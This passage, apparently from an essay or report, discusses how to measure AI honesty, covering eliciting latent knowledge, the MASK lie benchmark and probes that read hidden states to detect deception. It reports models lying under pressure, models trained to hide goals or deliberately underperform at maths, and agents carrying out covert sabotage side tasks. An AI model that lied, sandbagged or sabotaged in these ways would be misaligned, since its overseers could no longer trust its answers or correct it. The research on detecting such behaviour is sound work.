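Friedl and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers would then mean rewarding honest ones, at least where the developers can tell which answers are true. The proof relies on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024).

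Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision after learning how its environment has changed. If it decides optimally under a large enough range of changes, an observer can use its decisions alone to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success, including the probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction has an error proportional to the shortfall.

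The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor scores a point for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated, and 80% of patients are sick. We tell the doctor that a fraction $q$ of the patients, chosen at random, have already received a perfect cure. The chance that a given patient is sick is now $0.8(1-q)$. The doctor should stop treating when $q$ exceeds 0.375, because this chance then falls below one half. Someone who saw only that the doctor switched at 37.5% could calculate that the original rate was 0.5/0.625, or 80%. Making similar changes to other variables, such as symptoms and side effects, reveals which ones cause which.

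The conditions are very demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 70% of the time. We ask it to choose between two goals for its next ten presses: the door opens more than $k$ times, or it opens at most $k$ times. A competent robot chooses the first goal when $k$ is 6 and the second when $k$ is 7, which shows that the probability is somewhere near 0.7. Longer goals give better estimates. If an event has probability $P$, and the agent can pursue goals of up to $n$ steps with a failure rate of at most $\delta$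 relative to the best possible agent, the error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is about 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.075 for goals of 100.

An observer can recover nothing useful from an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if the agent does so perfectly. Its choices show which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

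### Whether a recoverable model is a representation

Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's decisions "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because anyone who had all the decisions could work out the model. Friedl and colleagues also treat the recovered model as what the agent believes. They say that such agents represent the world "either implicitly or explicitly", and try not to commit to a theory of belief. But Fodor's theory requires an explicit representation, so for him it matters whether the agent's representation is implicit or explicit.

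On one reading, the theorems are purely dispositional, because they concern what an agent would choose, whatever it is made of. An enormous table, like Block's conversation machine, could list the right decision for every possible change. An observer could recover a causal model from the table's decisions, but the figure of 80% would first appear in the observer's calculation. The table itself would contain neither the model nor any of the interacting sentences that Fodor took beliefs to be.

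On the other reading, the table doesn't matter because no real agent could store it. Suppose an environment has 20 yes-or-no variables. A change can leave each variable alone, flip it, or fix it at either value, so there are 4²⁰ possible changes, or about a trillion. If each variable has at most two direct causes, a causal model of the environment needs no more than 80 probabilities. An agent that copes with a trillion changes using limited memory almost certainly stores something much closer to the causal model than to the table, and uses it to decide. Richens and Everitt cite the Othello network as a case where researchers found such a structure and showed that the network used it.

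The second reading seems right about real systems, but its argument about efficiency goes beyond what the theorems prove. It also doesn't establish Fodor's theory, because a compact model could be more like a map than a set of sentences, and could be spread across a network with no separate part for each belief. Representationalists who accept map-like representations can take the theorems as a reason to expect a representation in any agent this capable, but the theorems don't show where it is.

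Using these theorems to find out what an AI believes also requires knowing what it wants. This is Chisholm's objection to defining belief by behaviour. If missing a sick patient is exactly as bad as treating a healthy one, the doctor who switches at 37.5% believes that 80% of patients are sick. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being sick is above one third, and the same switch implies a belief that 53% of patients are sick.

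In ELK, we don't know what the AI wants. If the weather reporter answers "cloudy" on a cold, still day, it may be a simulator that believes the day was sunny, or an honest agent that believes it was cloudy. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. His decision is false but honest. A dispositionalist would look at the weather reporter's other behavior, such as its estimate of how much electricity solar panels produced that day. This should help unless the AI has a reason to misreport that as well.

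### Looking inside for what the model knows

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover methods that use a model's hidden states, so researchers can try to avoid it with such methods. Truth probes usually learn from labelled statements, which again limits their training to questions that people can answer. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to find truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

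They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a probe on the two hidden states. If the probe gives these versions the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ of being correct, training minimises

$$\big(p_+ - (1-p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is correct. The second term stops the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average hidden state for each version, so that the probe couldn't just detect the words "Yes" and "No".

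This method can fail because many things besides truth are consistent in this way. If a prompt includes a character's opinion, the character agrees with exactly one of the two answers, so a probe that detects that opinion can get a perfect score. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. In the paper's experiments, the method tended to find the most prominent feature, which was sometimes a character's opinion. This is a serious problem for ELK, because what a person would believe about the diamond can be just as consistent as the truth. Christiano and colleagues had already worried that someone looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might find one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond".

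Testing such methods requires models that know an answer and misreport it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully, then applied the probes to prompts containing "Bob". The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and worked best in the middle layers. This was encouraging, but the models had learned to misreport from fairly little extra training, and the researchers already knew the right answers.

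Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals had a similar design but the opposite result. The probe trained on honest conversations had evidently learned to read the answer the model was supposed to give. In both experiments, the truth and the model's answer coincided in the probe's training data, just as the two reporters' answers do in ELK, so the training data alone didn't determine whether a probe would learn to read the truth or the model's answer.

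Recent methods still face this problem. Karvonen and colleagues' *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions in English about another model's hidden states, which is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. If an oracle learns only from questions that people can check, it might learn either to translate the hidden states or to predict what a well-informed person would say, and both could score equally well in training.

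## What the choice of account does to honesty evaluations

Feedback on answers can't guarantee an honest model, so developers have to test models for honesty after training them. A truthfulness test needs only an answer key, but an honesty test also needs a way to find out what the model believes. The number of lies an honesty test finds therefore depends on how it measures belief.

Developers have measured honesty in quite different ways. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 described its honesty tests as checking whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". By that standard, a model becomes more honest whenever it learns more facts. For its 2024 o1 system card, OpenAI looked for lies in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. xAI's 2025 risk framework uses MASK, which infers beliefs from a model's answers to neutral questions.

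### How MASK counts lies

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK in 2025 from 1,500 examples. Each is about a claim whose truth they could check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.
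2. They give the model a prompt that puts pressure on it to say something false. It might, for instance, ask for a press release on behalf of an official who wants poverty to look rare. If the model avoids committing itself, they record an evasion.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them. If the model says one thing under pressure and another when asked neutrally, it has lied.

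Comparing the neutral answers with the truth gives a separate accuracy score. The automatic labels agreed with the researchers' own in 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers told GPT-4o to step out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true, its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
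| Grok 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 45% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 27% | 26% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14% | 13% | 73% | 23% |

The main honesty score is the share of examples in which the model didn't lie. The tiny Llama model scores 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73%, although Claude gave an honest answer more than three times as often. Llama seldom lied because it seldom both had a belief and committed to an answer. In examples where they did both, Llama lied 49% of the time and Claude 36%.

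The forum post *Smarter models lie less* objects to this scoring because a model could score better by becoming more evasive or less consistent. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators replied that a model that always evades has told no outright lies. That seems fair to evasive models, but there is less reason to credit a model with honesty on subjects about which it has no belief. Without those examples, larger models still scored worse for honesty, but the trend was weaker.

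All four models in the table are old, and later ones have done much better. The same forum post reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning, avoided lying in 95% of cases. But Scale Labs explains that people wrote the prompts to work against specific 2024 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later model may do better partly because nobody designed the prompts to make it lie.

MASK's measure of belief is dispositional, since it is based on a pattern of answers rather than on hidden states. This is a reasonable shortcut for capable models, because Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts its other answers well. But the measure captures only a small part of what a dispositionalist would want to know. Five questions can test paraphrases and a few consequences, but not whether the model relies on the belief in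 a task. For one type of example, in which the prompt itself supplies the facts, MASK uses no neutral questions and assumes that the model believes what it has read.

### When a false statement is not a lie

MASK measures a model's belief in one conversation and its statement under pressure in another, so it has to assume that the pressure doesn't change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda question this assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. MASK's rule would count a model as lying if it said "Gemini" when asked neutrally and "Qwen" after such a prompt, even though it may have believed the prompt.

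The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. In one MASK prompt, it plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. An actor who says such a line isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so these guesses are only moderate evidence that it recognized the scenario as invented while answering.

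A third possibility is that the model has learned a reflex. Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model may not be trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum can play dead without a theory of what the predator will think. Researchers have to vary the situation to tell a reflex from a strategy. A strategic deceiver should change its approach when Alice is obviously suspicious.

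Researchers who look only for statements that the model believes to be false don't need to show that it wanted to mislead anyone, but they still need to know what it believed.

### A behavioural definition of deception

Ward and colleagues have defined belief, intention and deception entirely in terms of how an agent would behave. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain the definitions with a war game. An army has a 90% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. It knows its strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An enemy sees that choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets two points for avoiding attack and one point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

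The army's best policy is always to defend, and the enemy's is to attack only if the army retreats. A weak army gets two points if it defends, but if it retreats, it gets one point and is attacked.

On this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would had it observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. For example, when a weak army defends, the enemy stays away. The enemy would also have stayed away if it had seen that the army was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak, so it falsely believes that the army is strong.

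Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would stop acting to bring it about were the outcome guaranteed. If the enemy were certain to stay away, a weak army would get three points for retreating and two for defending, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack. An agent deceives another when it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other has a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share, so the weak army deceives its enemy.

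MASK writes the intent to mislead into its scenarios but doesn't test whether the model has that intent. The definition of intention suggests a way to test this. An evaluator could tell the model that the public will accept the official's policy whatever the press release says. If the model then gives the true poverty rate, it probably gave the false one earlier to influence the public. If it still gives the false rate, it may just be following instructions.

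On this definition, a deceiver only has to lack the belief it spreads. A model that invents a convincing statistic without knowing the real one could therefore be deceiving its readers. MASK would record that the model had no belief and so didn't lie. Both verdicts are defensible, but an evaluator who counts only lies would miss this case.

### Detectors that read hidden states

A detector that reads a model's hidden states doesn't have to rely on what the model says. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B as it processed simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on scenarios such as one where the model hides insider trading from its boss. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a logistic probe worked best.

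In the main result, the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected it, the detection rate on role-playing examples fell from 96% to 73%.

Such figures measure how often a detector agrees with someone's labels, and assigning those labels also requires a measure of what the model believes. Kretschmar and colleagues found that several detectors performed near chance in many settings of their benchmark, Liars' Bench (2025). In one setting, models are asked questions about dangerous science and told that a correct answer would help the user cause harm. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answered correctly under harmless wordings. Cooney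 and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies. A detector can't be expected to agree with wrong labels, though Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affected the published results.

Models that researchers have trained to lie raise the problem of reflexes again. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 new models and used only lies in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. One of these models wrote French sentences with feminine endings because it believed that the user was a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender.

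They graded detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested to 0.52 on these trained lies. A probe trained on the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to decide which examples were lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because anyone who shows that a model is lying has already detected the lie by some method. A benchmark can therefore contain only lies that some method detects.

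In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had much more success with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. They count a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model affirms it once they remove a source of pressure, or if the model could not have done well in training without accepting it. None of these tests uses hidden states. The second is essentially MASK's, and the third relies on the model's training history, as Dretske might. The probes read hidden states, but the researchers graded them against a mostly dispositional standard. Ying and colleagues had also used such a standard when they found that their probes failed to detect sycophantic lies.

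In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have that goal. The probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUC of 0.995, which would have been impossible from the text alone.

Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the probe's median AUC was 0.908, while the model's own logit margin on a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" reached 0.913. The probe therefore adds little to the output scores here.

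The probe's AUC was only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed that it had the goal of underperforming. When they put an example of its deliberate failures into the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the example could have given the model the belief as well as revealed it. Researchers who explain a probe's failures by saying that the model had no belief also need evidence from outside the probe, because otherwise no result could show that the probe had missed a lie.

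### Whether a role-playing model believes its lines

A probe can also help with the problem of role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and wrote false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They then tested whether a truth probe's score for these claims changed, whether the models defended the claims when challenged, and whether the models relied on them in further reasoning.

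System prompts made Llama 3.3 70B claim the character's identity every time, but they barely changed how it represented the truth. The researchers also trained models in three ways. In the table, a movement of 1 would take a claim from the average score of false statements to the average score of true ones.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in further reasoning |
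|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice, producing general misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The 0.28 is for different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

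The model that had only learned to answer questions in character doesn't seem to believe in the aether on either account. It often withdrew its claim that the aether exists while still speaking as Darwin. Calling the original claim a lie would be odd, because a user who asks for Darwin expects Darwin's opinions. Under MASK's rule, however, it would be a lie if the model gave the modern answer to neutral questions.

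The two accounts differ on the model with deeper character training. It defends the claim and reasons from it, so a dispositionalist can say that it has come to believe much of what Darwin believed and is speaking honestly. A representationalist who trusts the probe would say that the model still represents the claim as mostly false. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. In the first group of models, a claim's probe score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it. The chance that it would rose from about 7% for low-scoring claims to 27% for high-scoring ones.

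### Counting lies in 100 false statements

Suppose a model makes 100 false statements under pressure. Neutral questioning finds a contrary belief behind 60 of them, a probe finds one behind 45, and 40 statements appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Probe finds a contrary belief | Probe does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questioning finds a contrary belief** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
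| **Questioning does not** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 45 | 55 | 100 |

An evaluator who uses questioning to determine what the model knows reports 60 lies, and one who uses the probe reports 45. An evaluator who requires both kinds of evidence reports 40, and one who accepts either reports 65.

The 20 statements that only questioning identifies could be lies that the probe missed, or the pressured prompt could have changed the model's belief, so that the model was sincere when it made them. Running the probe during the neutral questions as well would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe detects the true belief there but not under pressure, the belief may have changed. If the probe doesn't detect the true belief in either setting, the probe is probably at fault.

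Neutral questioning also produces errors. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time.

The five statements that only the probe flags could be lies that the model keeps up even under neutral questioning, which is the case people worry about most. They could also be false alarms. If the probe wrongly flags 10% of sincere statements, it should produce about four false alarms among these 40, so the five would be weak evidence of lying. If it wrongly flags only 1%, the five need another explanation.

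An evaluator can also correct the probe's count for its known errors. If it detects a share $t$ of lies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other statements, the estimated number of lies is

$$L = \frac{45 - 100f}{t - f}$$

If $f$ is 1%, a detection rate of 96% gives an estimate of about 46 lies, and a rate of 73% gives about 61. These are the rates for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method before and after the correction, so a mistake in setting one threshold could change the estimate by 15 lies. The second estimate is close to the 60 lies found by questioning, but this is weak confirmation. Researchers measure detection rates on statements they have already labelled as lies, usually on behavioural evidence, and the rates may not hold for other kinds of lie.

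### What to report under each account

A dispositionalist should report how many neutral questions the model answered, how they were worded, and how often the answers agreed. They should also report how the model behaves after the pressure stops and whether it uses the supposed belief in a task. If the model tells a customer that a bridge is open but plans its own delivery route to avoid the bridge, that is better evidence of a lie than another answer to a neutral question. An interpretationist would use the same evidence to ask whether attributing a lie predicts the model's behaviour better than attributing role-play or confusion.

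A representationalist should report the data the probe was trained on, which layers it reads, and how often it flags sincere statements from the same model in similar conversations. They should also report whether altering the pattern the probe detects changes what the model says or does. The detectors described here have mostly been tested on how well they classify statements, so their results don't yet show that the model uses the patterns they detect.

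On either account, a single honesty score leaves out too much. It would be better to publish the full table, with counts of evasions and of statements on which the model had no belief, so that readers could apply their own rule.

### Whether practice needs a theory of belief

Someone who monitors AI systems might object that they don't need to choose between these accounts, because if a probe catches sabotage, they don't care whether it responds to lying or to something that usually accompanies lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on software agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. Another model labelled each step by whether it served that task, which requires no view about what the agent believed. On one large model, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a language model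 reading the agent's actions did.

Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors and consider it plausible. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could count false statements whatever the model believes, or check whether a model behaves differently when it is obvious that someone is testing it. The objection is right for many purposes, since a company that wants fewer false statements in its product, for example, can count them.

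The choice of account matters when someone has to decide what to do about a false statement. A model that tells patients the wrong dose because it learned the wrong dose needs better information, but more medical training won't help a model that knows the right dose and gives the wrong one to please a manufacturer. Cooney and colleagues' strong hope is that detectors could support claims such as that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developers' control. They conclude that current methods are far from this. Such a claim also has no clear meaning until someone says what would count as the model having that belief.

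Evaluators have to choose a rule for deciding what a model knows, but they don't have to settle the philosophical dispute. Suppose a company refuses to release any model that lies in more than half of the 100 statements. The model in the example fails if the company relies on questioning alone or accepts either kind of evidence, and passes if the company relies on the probe alone or requires both.
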